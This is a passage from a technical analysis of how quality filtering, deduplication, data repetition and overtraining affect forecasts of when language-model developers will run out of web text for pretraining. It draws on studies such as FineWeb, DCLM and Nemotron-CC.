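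Gains from rewriting are hard to interpret as data savings, because the rewriting model usually adds knowledge from its own training text. The self-distillation experiment by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem, since the teacher was trained on only the same 200 million tokens. The teacher generated new passages instead of rephrasing old ones, but the experiment shows that a model's own output can add something to the text it was trained on.

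Chai and Xiong tried a milder change, in which the same words are split into different tokens on each pass. This helped only when the text was repeated heavily, and it makes every pass longer because the text is split into more tokens. They note that the developers of ERNIE, Baidu's family of language models, use the technique in large-scale training.

### The cost at the forecast's scale

| Method | Largest test | Extra training compute | Use by developers |
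|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.5 billion parameters | none per step | routine at λ = 0.1 |
| Ensembles and distillation | eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter model | one full run per member, plus the student's | distillation is common for small models |
| Diffusion | 8 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens; 1.7 billion on 10 billion | over 100 times for best results | commercial models exist, including one from Google DeepMind |
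| Rewriting | see text | about a third, with an equally large rewriter | reported gains in ordinary models |

At the forecast's growth rate, a threefold data saving would delay full use of the text stock by 1.3 years, and the ensemble's measured 3.75-fold saving would delay it by 1.5 years. The compute for such runs would take much longer to become available. Kim and colleagues put growth in pre-training compute at fourfold a year, and at that rate the hundredfold increase for diffusion would take 3.3 years.

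The ensemble would take even longer. A Chinchilla-optimal pass over 102 trillion tokens needs about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The ensemble would need 11,000 times as much, which is about 700 times the compute of the run in the forecast, or nearly five years of growth. Versions of these methods that use less compute would save less text. They could still make undertraining more productive in the years after the stock of text is fully used, when developers would have more compute than they could use on fresh text.

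## How quality filtering changes the supply of text

Quality filtering changes how much text developers have to reuse, which affects the forecast more than better training methods that change how often they can reuse it. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text. The makers of the best-known open corpora report keeping from less than 2% to 42% of their starting text. Much of this spread arises because the teams measure from different starting points. One starts from raw pages in every language, and another from English text that has already passed several filters.

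### From web pages to training text

Most open corpora come from Common Crawl, so the crawler's choice of pages is the first selection, made before any filter runs. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens. But Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no filter can recover a page Common Crawl never fetched.

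The first processing step extracts the main text from a page's HTML. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these include menus, advertisements and copyright notices. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared these files with the output of two stricter extraction programs on about 900,000 pages. The average page had 2,824 tokens in the ready-made files, and 1,329 and 1,179 tokens with the stricter programs. Models trained on the stricter text scored about 24 on CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which guessing scores zero, while models trained on the ready-made files scored about 21.

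The forecast's raw stock probably includes most of this clutter. Villalobos and colleagues used a figure of 7,000 bytes of text per page, which is close to the 6,580 characters that Li and colleagues found in the ready-made files and about twice what the stricter programs left. If the match is not a coincidence, stricter extraction alone would cut the 510 trillion raw tokens by about half, before any quality filtering.

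Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, then kept only pages that a language detector rated as English with a score of at least 0.65. They also blocked 4.6 million domains, mostly fraudulent or adult sites. Together with extraction, these steps left 48% of the original documents. The language filter removes pages in Hindi or Portuguese regardless of their quality. The forecast counts text in all languages, so pages removed for their language should not lower its survival rate.

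Penedo and colleagues then used hand-written rules to remove pages with many repeated lines, unusual lengths or too many symbols, and to delete stray lines such as navigation buttons. This step removed about half of the remaining documents, leaving 23% of the original number.

How much text a rule removes depends on its exact wording. The rule used for C4 dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, which removes about 30% of the tokens in the crawl it was applied to. For the FineWeb corpus, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, dropped only documents in which at most 12% of the lines end in punctuation, which removes about 10%. Rules can also remove good text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, found that a standard set of rules discarded 18% of the tokens that a classifier had rated as high quality. When they applied the rules only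 to pages without that rating, the score on MMLU rose from 54.1% to 57.5%, and the average on the other tests hardly changed.

A deduplication program computes a short fingerprint for each document from its sequences of a few words, treats documents with closely matching fingerprints as copies, and keeps only one of them. The RefinedWeb team also deleted long passages that recurred word for word. Deduplication halved the corpus again, leaving just over 10% of the original documents, with 5 trillion tokens.

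The RefinedWeb team stopped there to avoid the biases of a learned filter. Many later corpora add a classifier that scores each document. For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, based only on words and pairs of words, on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages. They kept the top-scoring tenth of the documents, and a looser threshold gave worse models. The choice of good examples mattered even more. Models scored 41.0 on CORE when the examples were written instructions with answers and popular explanations from a Reddit forum, but 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles. In another test, selecting pages that many other sites link to gave worse models than skipping the selection.

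FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected by a different kind of classifier. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value at school level. They then trained a small model to predict these grades, applied it to all of FineWeb, and kept the pages with a predicted grade of 3 or more.

### Web text in place of curated text

Filtering has both raised and lowered forecasts of the text supply. In 2023 it increased the estimated stock of usable text, because filtered web pages proved to be an acceptable substitute for books and papers. Stricter filters then reduced the stock by discarding most of those pages.

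Evidence for the first effect comes from RefinedWeb, a corpus drawn from a web crawl. Models trained only on it did better on a broad set of language tasks than models trained on The Pile, which is mostly curated text, and matched GPT-3 models trained with the same amount of compute. The team blocked Wikipedia, arXiv and other well-known curated sources, so copies of them in the crawl can hardly explain the result.

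Li and colleagues tested the question more directly. They compared models trained on web text alone with models for which a third of that text was replaced with curated text from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange. The replacement raised the CORE score by 2.2 points for C4 and by 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. By this test, the original RefinedWeb result was slightly overstated, since RefinedWeb still gained from curated text. The gain disappeared when a good enough classifier had filtered the web text, as in DCLM-Baseline.

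Mathematics and code are exceptions. Li and colleagues report that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weaker at both, and they added collections of both for their largest run. The Falcon models, for which RefinedWeb was made, were also trained on some curated text. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that 84% of their training mix of 3.5 trillion tokens was web text.

The gain in supply was still large. RefinedWeb, which contained only English text from one public archive, had nearly half as many tokens as Epoch's 2022 estimate for all the high-quality text in the world.

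### Copies within one crawl and across many

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web every month or so, and each snapshot includes many pages from earlier ones. A developer can remove duplicates within each snapshot or across all of them. If the same page appears in 50 snapshots, the first method keeps 50 copies and the second keeps one.

FineWeb's 96 snapshots held about 36 trillion tokens of English text after basic filtering. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, while deduplicating all of them together left 4 trillion. Each distinct piece of text left by the first method therefore appears about five times on average.

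Penedo and colleagues had expected the smaller set to produce better models, but its models were hardly better than those trained on the text with all its copies, and clearly worse than those trained on RefinedWeb. To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013. They had deduplicated from the newest snapshot backwards, so an old snapshot kept only text that no later one contained. This removed about 90% of the 2013 text. They trained one model on the remaining 31 billion tokens and another on the removed text, after taking out copies within it. The model trained on the removed text did better. The text that had been kept contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

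A plausible explanation is that good pages tend to stay online, so counting each page only once removes the extra weight they had. Penedo and colleagues suspect that deduplication helps mainly by removing text with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing text with fewer than about a hundred copies can do harm. They therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately. A few more filtering rules then reduced the 20 trillion tokens to the 15 trillion in the published FineWeb.

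Li and colleagues found no such harm in a similar test. They split a sample of the crawl into parts and removed copies only within each part. The full pipeline would yield 3.9 trillion tokens with 32 parts and 1.3 trillion with one. Models trained on the smaller set scored 41.7 on CORE, compared with 40.6 for the larger set. But they ran their classifier after deduplicating, and the classifier may have removed the kind of leftover text that hurt the results of the FineWeb test.

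Only the count of unique tokens across all snapshots makes sense for a forecast of supply. The published sizes of several corpora are much larger than this count. Su and colleagues estimate that DCLM-Baseline has 1.0 trillion unique tokens out of 3.8 trillion, and FineWeb-Edu 0.2 trillion out of 1.3 trillion. If the last few rules removed about the same share of unique text as of copies, FineWeb has around 3 trillion unique tokens. One pass over its 15 trillion tokens is then equivalent to about five passes over the unique text, and popular pages appear far more often. Multiplying 15 trillion by four useful epochs would assume that about 20 passes over the unique text are useful.

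### What the open corpora keep

| Corpus | Tokens in | Tokens out | Survival rate | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Common Crawl, counted in documents | 5 trillion | just over 10% of documents in all languages | matches GPT-3 models at equal compute |
| FineWeb | 36 trillion | 15 trillion | 42% of English text that passed basic filters | better models than other open web corpora of the time |
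| FineWeb-Edu | 15 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 9% of FineWeb | MMLU up from 33% to 37%, ARC (science questions) from 46% to 57% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 240 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 1.6% of raw text in all languages, with repeat visits to pages | close to Llama 3 8B on MMLU with 6.6 times less compute |
| Nemotron-CC | 99 snapshots of Common Crawl | 4.4 trillion, plus 1.9 trillion of model-written text | see the next part | level with DCLM-Baseline on MMLU, with four times as many unique tokens |

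The 1.6% for DCLM-Baseline is far below the forecast's 10% to 40% partly because it is calculated from an inflated total of 240 trillion tokens. Those tokens come from 200 billion documents, but Common Crawl has only about 75 billion distinct web addresses, so many of the documents are repeat captures of the same address. Roughly half of the documents are also in languages that DCLM-Baseline was meant to exclude.

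Nemotron-CC was a response to such strict filters. Su and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted enough unique text for a run of 15 trillion tokens, and they showed that strict classifiers miss a lot of good pages. In one snapshot, only 10% of the pages rated as high quality by either the FineWeb-Edu or the DCLM classifier were rated that way by both. The researchers then combined three classifiers and gave each document the highest of its three scores. This method rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 8% for the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 11% for DCLM's. Models trained on the larger selection averaged 59.4 on ten tests, compared with 59.0 and 58.4 for models trained on the two smaller selections.

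Su and colleagues also used a 12-billion-parameter model to rewrite the worst tenth of their text in the style of Wikipedia. Training on the rewritten pages instead of the originals raised the average score by 1.5 points, although the MMLU score fell by about one point. Rewriting can therefore make some text that fails a filter usable, but a tenth of the corpus is too little to change the supply much.

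More recent corpora still leave the size of the supply uncertain. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) offers 24 trillion tokens of categorised web text. That is about six times as much as FineWeb's English text after deduplication across snapshots, so it probably includes either many copies or a lot of text in other languages. Developers who use only permissively licensed text have far less. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes its roughly 2 trillion tokens, in many languages, as the largest fully open dataset for pre-training, and gives a figure of 1 trillion for a similar project, the Common Pile. In 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* still discussed the same two openly licensed collections, alongside training sets of up to 20 trillion tokens for current models.

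Developers may also filter out new text. Li and colleagues excluded everything that Common Crawl collected after 2022, partly to avoid pages written by language models. If other developers become as cautious, web growth will add less to the stock than the forecast's 0% to 10% a year.

### The forecast at lower survival rates

The effective stock is proportional to the survival rate. With 510 trillion raw tokens and four useful epochs, it is

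510 trillion × survival rate × 4

and the date of full use follows from datasets of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 that grow 2.4 times a year:

| Survival rate, as a share of the raw stock | Effective stock | Years from 2024 to full use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 400 trillion | 4.2 |
| 10% | about 200 trillion | 3.4 |
| 2% | about 40 trillion | 1.6 |

Halving the share of text that survives filtering would make the date when all the text is used less than ten months earlier. Cutting that share from 20% to 2% would make the date 2.6 years earlier and put it in 2025, at about the end of the range in the abandoned 2022 forecast.

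Comparing filtered corpora with the raw text counted in the forecast indicates which row is realistic. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the distinct pages in Common Crawl hold 130 trillion raw tokens. If 45% of these are English, as the share of English pages suggests, there are about 58 trillion raw English tokens. The 4.4 trillion unique tokens of Nemotron-CC are 7.5% of this, the 1.0 trillion of DCLM-Baseline are 1.7%, and the 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu are 0.3%. These percentages are rough, since each team splits text into tokens differently. But even if Common Crawl holds only 100 trillion tokens, the low end of the forecast's range, Nemotron-CC's share is just under 10%.

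This is a problem for the forecast, because Nemotron-CC as a whole is not strictly filtered. Nearly 30% of its original text is in the two lowest of its five quality grades, so most of the missing text must have been clutter or copies. The forecasters applied a survival rate for deduplicated text to a stock that still contained copies, and that error now looks large. At a survival rate of 7.5%, the effective stock is about 150 trillion tokens and would be fully used 1.1 years sooner than at 20%.

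(FineWeb supports the same conclusion. Its makers used a different extraction program and different rules, and also ended up with about 4 trillion tokens when they deduplicated across all snapshots.)

The 7.5% could still be too low for the web as a whole. The forecast assumes that the three quarters of the indexed web outside Common Crawl resemble the quarter inside it, but a developer with a better crawler might find less duplication there, or more. The 2% row is about right for a developer who wants only text that passes the DCLM classifier, but developers can use more than that. Su and colleagues combined classifiers and more than doubled the amount of high-quality text without making the models worse. At the forecast's growth rate, that would delay a shortage by about eleven months.

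### Whether better text makes up for the smaller stock

One objection to the 2% row is that a developer who trains on better text needs less of it. If strict filtering leaves a tenth of the text but a model learns ten times as much from each token, the filtered text is as useful for training as the full supply.

The largest measured saving comes from FineWeb-Edu. A model trained on it reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, another open web corpus, needed about 300 billion to match that score. Penedo and colleagues call this almost ten times fewer tokens, though the ratio of the two figures is 7.9. This would nearly make up for a tenfold loss of text.

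The benefit of filtering depends heavily on the test, however. MMLU consists of exam questions, and the classifier selects pages that resemble school lessons. Su and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with a less strictly filtered version about four times as large, at 5.4 trillion tokens. Models trained on the two had the same average score over ten tests, but the one trained on the stricter version scored 3 points higher on hard science questions and 5 points lower on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning. Penedo and colleagues also found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better than one trained on FineWeb, but predicted ordinary web pages and much of social media less well.

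Li and colleagues make a broader claim for DCLM-Baseline, based on a comparison with Llama 3 8B. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.7% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% after training on 15 trillion. The two were almost level on CORE. Their model used about 5.8 times fewer tokens and, because it is also smaller, about 6.6 times less compute. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result, since removing the matching questions and answers from the training text did not lower the score in a smaller run. But the two models come from different organisations. Li and colleagues also added code and mathematics to the mix and finished training on an even more strictly filtered selection, so the classifier accounts for only part of the saving.

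The smaller experiments better isolate the classifier's effect. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, training settings and number of tokens (138 billion), adding the classifier raised the CORE score from 39.7 to 44.1. Doubling the training tokens raised the score by 4.8 points for DCLM-Baseline and by 3.2 for FineWeb-Edu. Adding the classifier therefore raised the score about as much as training on 2 to 2.6 times as many tokens would.

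The next table applies each saving to the 40 trillion tokens that remain at a survival rate of 2%, and compares the result with the 400 trillion at 20%:

| Basis of the saving | Factor by which fewer tokens suffice | Equivalent stock of less filtered text | Full use sooner than at 20% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 1 | 40 trillion | 2.6 years |
| DCLM classifier, same model and settings, CORE | 2 to 2.6 | 80 to 105 trillion | 1.5 to 1.8 years |
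| DCLM model against Llama 3 8B | 5.8 | 230 trillion | 0.6 years |
| FineWeb-Edu against Matrix, MMLU | 7.9 | 320 trillion | 0.3 years |

None of the measured savings makes up for the whole loss. The most trustworthy one, from the controlled comparison, makes up for about a third of the lost time. All of these figures come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found that filters rank in nearly the same order at 400 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but the size of the saving could still change as models grow.

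The table also assumes that developers respond to better text by using less of it, but they may instead use the same amount to train a better model. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. Its average across ten tests was also slightly higher. A developer who makes this choice reaches full use as early as the "no saving" row implies, but with a more capable model.

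Short experiments also don't show the full downside of strict filtering. A run of 138 billion tokens doesn't use up the trillion unique tokens that the DCLM classifier leaves, so it doesn't need the discarded text. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens would have to go through the selected text about 15 times or add back some lower-quality pages.

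## Choosing between repeating good text and adding weaker text

A developer who has already trained on all of a strictly filtered dataset can lengthen the run by repeating the dataset or by loosening the filter to admit weaker pages. Good text loses value with every pass, while the weaker text is new to the model but less useful from the start. The better choice depends on how quickly the good text loses value, how much worse the added text is, and how long the run will be.

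### A starting value and a decay for each quality band

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this choice with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Their pool held 128 million image–caption pairs from the web, and a widely used filter kept the best-matched tenth. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered tenth scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average than models trained on the whole pool. Beyond about 450 million samples, models trained on the whole pool did better. By then, a model trained on the filtered tenth had seen each pair about 35 times.

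To predict when a developer should loosen the filter, the researchers divided the pool into quality bands. In their law, error y falls with the number of samples seen, n, as

y = a·n^b + d

where d is the error that remains however long training lasts, and b is negative and differs between bands. Leaving d aside, one more sample changes the error by b·y/n, so a band with a larger b (ignoring the sign) is more useful. Repetition shrinks b:

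b after k earlier passes = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

with τ as the half-life in passes. The fitted b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After four passes, the best tenth was worth less than a first look at the fourth.

A small example shows what this implies. Suppose a developer has two bands of equal size with these starting values, and both lose 14% of their value per pass, a rate chosen to match the crossover after four passes. At any moment y/n is the same whichever band the next sample comes from, so the developer can compare the values of b directly:

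| Pass | Strong band | Weak band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.114 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 0.085 | 0.047 |

A developer with enough compute for four passes over one band should use them all on the strong band. With enough for eight, the developer should use six on the strong band and two on the weak one. The best filter therefore becomes less strict as compute grows, but the strong band still gets four more passes than the weak one, however long the run lasts.

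The example leaves out the effect of mixing bands. In Goyal and colleagues' proposed law, mixing slows the decay, because CLIP training compares each image with many captions and a larger pool offers far more comparisons. In their full calculation, the best tenth works best up to about 100 million samples, the best fifth up to 350 million, and the best 30% after that. The switches come after about eight passes over the best tenth and 14 over the best fifth. These numbers can't be applied to language models, which don't learn by comparing pairs. The researchers also don't know whether their constants would hold for a pool a hundred times larger.

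### Ten passes over a strict filter

The same choice arises in training language models. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered dataset, with one pass over the larger set from which a classifier had picked it as the top tenth. Ten passes over the filtered text gave the better model at every compute budget tested, up to 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion training tokens.

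The result depended on stronger weight decay. For the largest model, the CORE scores were:

| Passes over the strictly filtered text | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of passes. That would roughly triple it for ten passes, though doubling it did better in this table. With the best setting, ten passes scored 2.7 points lower than fresh text of the same quality, and loosening the filter lowered the score by more.

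When the researchers repeated C4, the larger set and DCLM-Baseline, the returns diminished in much the same way, so the strictly filtered text lost value about as fast as the rest. Repeating it still helped because the text in the larger set was worse. The advantage also depended on tokens per parameter. Models trained on more tokens for their size could repeat the strict set more times before a single pass over the larger set worked as well.

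This result suggests that strict filters reduce the usable supply of text by less than their survival rates imply. Keeping 2% of the raw text and reading it ten times allows a training run as long as one pass over 20%, and probably yields a better model. But the forecast assumes about four passes over the 20%. A developer with the 2% would need about 40 passes to match that, four times as many as Fang and colleagues tested. They expect a couple of passes over the larger set to beat heavy repetition of the smaller one when text is much scarcer than compute.

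### Giving some documents more copies than others

A developer can also repeat some documents more than others. Anyone who trains on DCLM-Baseline already does this, because its makers left many copies in. Fang and colleagues found that copies made up 33% of a version built from a small part of the crawl, but 83% of a version built from 20 times as many files. If the total amount of text grew in proportion to the number of files, the amount of distinct text grew only about fivefold.

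A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a 138-billion-token sample scored 34.1 on CORE when the sample kept duplicate documents in their natural proportions, and 44.4 when the sample was random and had few duplicates. Keeping one copy of each document that appeared at least seven times in the data raised the score to 45.8, even though this removed over 96% of the documents. The number of copies is therefore a useful sign of quality, but a model gains little from reading them all.

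The researchers then used each document's quality ranking to decide how many copies to include. When good documents were plentiful, using one copy of each of the best ones scored 46.1, while using four copies of each document in a smaller selection scored 44.6. When they shrank the pool until repetition was unavoidable, the best scheme used up to five copies of the top documents and fewer of the others. It scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for schemes that used about the same number of copies of every selected document. That difference is small and comes from single runs.

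Chai and Xiong found that concentrating repeats on fewer samples raises loss even when model size, unique tokens and training tokens stay the same. Extra copies of the best documents therefore help only if their higher quality outweighs this increase in loss.

### Mixtures with one scarce source

Most training sets combine a few small, valuable sources with a large amount of web text. If h is the share of training tokens from the scarce source, then

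passes over the scarce source = h × D / (its unique tokens)

and the web text may never repeat at all. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models of 101 to 805 million parameters on such mixtures. In the main series, 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German were scarce and English was plentiful. Loss on held-out German was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes, several times the four epochs usually recommended for a whole dataset.

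The fresh English text makes this possible by keeping the model learning while the German repeats, and it makes up most of the mixture. For the 50-million-token set, the best share of German ranged from 9.5% for a 101-million-parameter model to 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters.

The researchers' law builds this in by discounting only the scarce source:

effective data = (1 − h)·D + τ·D_T

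Here D_T is the effective data from the scarce source, which levels off with repetition as in the 2023 formula, and τ (unrelated to the half-life above) is the value of a scarce token relative to a generic one. The English part never levels off. The loss falls as a power of the effective data, with an added penalty proportional to h.

Sedova and colleagues used their law to choose h and counted how many training tokens each choice wasted compared with the best h. The median waste was 26%, against 88% for a law that treats repeated tokens as fresh and 31% for one with decay modelled on Goyal and colleagues' work. Their law is a rough guide, since in the worst tenth of cases the choices made with it wasted 76% or more.

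The 15 to 20 passes are best for predicting German, but a developer who wants a good general model would also consider the loss on English and might stop sooner.

The same study compared looser and stricter quality filters. The top 1% of documents held only 26 million tokens, so giving it even a tenth of a 30-billion-token run would mean about 115 passes. At 30 billion tokens, the best mixture built on the top 10% had a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%. The top 5% was ahead until about 5 billion tokens. This fits with Fang and colleagues' success with ten passes over a top tenth, because the stricter filter becomes clearly worse only after far more than ten passes.

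Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found lower optimal repeat counts in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. They repeated mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text up to seven times within web text, with each run at a fixed ratio of more than 100 tokens per parameter. About five passes worked best for mathematics, and fewer worked best for the other domains. The best count hardly changed when the unique domain text varied from a fortieth to a tenth of the run.

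When Li, Gu and colleagues enlarged the domain text along with the model, the best number of passes rose slightly with model size. Sedova and colleagues kept their German dataset the same size and found that larger models did best with fewer passes. Chai and Xiong saw the same difference between their own growing and fixed datasets.

How the type of text affects repetition is less clear. Li, Gu and colleagues report that domains with lower loss benefit from more repetition, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and the best number of repetitions. Chai and Xiong found that less varied text, which is easier to predict, loses its value faster when repeated. Li, Gu and colleagues mixed each domain with web text, while Chai and Xiong trained on each source alone, which may explain some of the disagreement. The correlation is also based on only four domains, so a fifth could weaken it considerably.

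### A recipe for text of mixed quality

Researchers can treat web text itself as a mixture of good and weak sources. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance sorted 3.7 trillion deduplicated English tokens into six quality bands. They trained 27 models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, at 3.6 times the Chinchilla ratio, on mixtures that favoured the best text to different degrees.

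In their law, a model gathers "information" from each band. The total is the sum over bands of

f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

where f is the information per token, M the band's unique tokens, R the number of passes, K the training tokens in the whole run, and λ a rate that depends on model size. Better bands have a higher f. Each pass adds less than the one before, so a band can supply only a limited amount, and eventually a weaker band has more left to offer. The loss falls as the total rises, as 3.74 × information^(−0.044). On larger runs, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, the predictions were off by 0.15% on average.

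Liu and colleagues observed the limit directly with an 850-million-parameter model. When trained on a mixture that repeated the top 5% of the text about 16 times, the model at first performed as well as it did with about ten repetitions, but it later improved more slowly and ended worse.

The researchers then used the law to find a good recipe for a 2.5-billion-parameter model. The training run was as long as the whole source dataset, enough to use all the text once. Instead, the recipe took 50% of its tokens from the top 5% of the text, 49% from the next 15%, and 1% from the band below. The run therefore made ten passes through the best text and slightly more than three through the next band, and used almost nothing from the remaining 80%. The recipe beat the fixed mixtures it was tested against. But the researchers calculated their loss from scores on five question-answering and reasoning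 tests, and quality classifiers tend to give higher scores to pages that help with such tests.

### Why small trials choose the wrong number of passes

Developers usually test data mixtures in short training runs and use the best one for the full run. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows how this fails when a source is scarce. The researchers mixed WikiText, which contains 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles, with web text. They looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText after 3.74 billion training tokens.

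For the largest model tested, with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, which meant about five passes over it. In a trial one-sixteenth as long, WikiText alone did best, because training made only two passes over it, which does no harm. Using WikiText alone in the full run would take 32 passes.

The remedy is to shrink WikiText to a sixteenth as well, so that every mixture repeats it as often in the trial as in the full run. This reduced the error in the predicted share of web text from 0.85 to 0.10. Without this correction, Zhou and colleagues had to extrapolate from two trials of different lengths to get a similar error, 0.09. Together, those trials used about 19% as many tokens as the full run, compared with 6% for the single corrected trial. The correction failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters. That model needed about 24 passes, and the shrunken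 WikiText had too little distinct text for it to learn from.

Results from small models can be misleading, just like those from short runs. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) kept a scarce source of 100 million tokens at 80% of the mixture and varied the number of passes for models of 35 to 520 million parameters. At 520 million, the best counts they tested were eight for medical papers and 12 for court decisions. Using the counts that had worked best at 80 million would have raised the loss by 0.85 for the medical papers and 2.49 for the court decisions. On a third corpus, of mathematical and scientific text, going from 16 passes to eight lowered the loss by about 0.5 and halved the training tokens.

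The damage is large because the repeated text dominates the mixture and the models are trained on very little text for their size. Eight passes amount to 1 billion training tokens, or about two per parameter. Wang and Kanamori recommend extrapolating the whole loss curve from several small models and then trying three candidate repetition counts at the larger size. On both the medical and the legal text, the three candidates included the best of the seven counts tested. Li, Gu and colleagues offer a simpler rule for runs in which the text grows with the model. A count that is safe for a small model should be safe for a larger one at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

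| Study | Repeated text | Setting | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | German, 50 million to 1 billion tokens | 101 to 805 million parameters, mostly fresh English | up to 15–20 |
| Li, Gu and colleagues | mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text | over 100 training tokens per parameter | about 5 for mathematics, fewer for the others |
| Liu and colleagues | web text sorted by quality | 2.5 billion parameters | 10 for the top 5%, about 3 for the next 15% |
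| Zhou and colleagues | WikiText, 117 million tokens | 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters | about 24 for the smallest model, 5 for the largest |
| Wang and Kanamori | medical or legal text, 100 million tokens | 520 million parameters, 80% repeated text | 8 and 12 |

### What developers do

Developers were repeating sources unequally before these laws existed. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on Wikipedia more than three times over but barely repeated its main web collection. The Allen Institute for AI did something similar within web text for Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, by giving the best documents extra weight in the training mix. Both choices match the experiments in making more passes over better text, though DeepMind's counts are well below the ten or more that worked best for some of the small models.

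Some developers save their best text for the end of training instead, as Meta did for Llama 3 and the DCLM team did for its largest run. Fang and colleagues compared this approach with mixing the good text in throughout training. In their test of a 7-billion-parameter model, the CORE score depended on the amount of good text rather than its position. When DCLM-Baseline made up a fifth of the training text, the score was 41.6 with either arrangement.

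### One multiplier for the whole web

The 2024 forecast multiplies all text left after filtering by the same factor, with a middle value of about 3.9. But a developer who followed the experimental results would train on the best pages many times and on the weakest ones once or not at all.

Repeating strong text more often than weak text improves the model, but it doesn't increase the total amount of effective data. In the two-band example, an average of four passes becomes six over the strong band and two over the weak one. Under the 2023 formula, these are worth 5.3 and 2.0 times the unique text, or 3.6 on average, compared with 3.7 for four passes over everything. At the forecast's growth rate, the difference moves the date of full use by about two weeks.

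The fixed multiplier is a bigger problem because the forecast sets it separately from the survival rate. Developers choose the two together, and the best combination changes with the length of the run. In the ByteDance recipe, repeating the best text ten times was worthwhile while most of the dataset was still unused. Under the law, runs with more compute would use more of the weaker bands, so the survival rate would rise as the shortage approached. If it rose from 20% to 40% and the multiplier stayed the same, full use would come about 0.8 years later.

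The highest repeat counts can't be used to enlarge the multiplier. The German text could be repeated for 15 to 20 passes because it was a small part of an otherwise fresh mixture. At full use, the developer is repeating the whole usable web and has no larger body of fresh text to mix it with.

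## Why developers train on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio

The date of full use depends on demand as well as supply, and half of the forecast's demand estimate assumes that developers train at the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers use far more text than that. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A model's overtraining factor, k, is its tokens per parameter divided by the Chinchilla ratio, so Llama 3 8B has a k of about 94.

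Developers overtrain because the Chinchilla ratio leaves out the cost of running the model. A smaller model trained on enough extra text can match a larger one, and although it costs more to train, it costs less to run.

### The cheapest model of a given quality

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out when this trade pays. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, against six in training. If the model serves S tokens over its lifetime, counting both the users' prompts and its answers, the total compute is

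C = 6ND + 2NS

The developer wants the lowest total for a given loss. Making the model 1% smaller saves 1% of the whole sum and raises the loss by 1% of α × A/N^α. Adding 1% more text costs 1% of the training part, 6ND, and lowers the loss by 1% of β × B/D^β. At the cheapest combination, the developer can't save anything by trading one for the other, so both changes affect the loss equally per operation:

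(α × A/N^α) / (6ND + 2NS) = (β × B/D^β) / 6ND

This simplifies to

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + S/3D)

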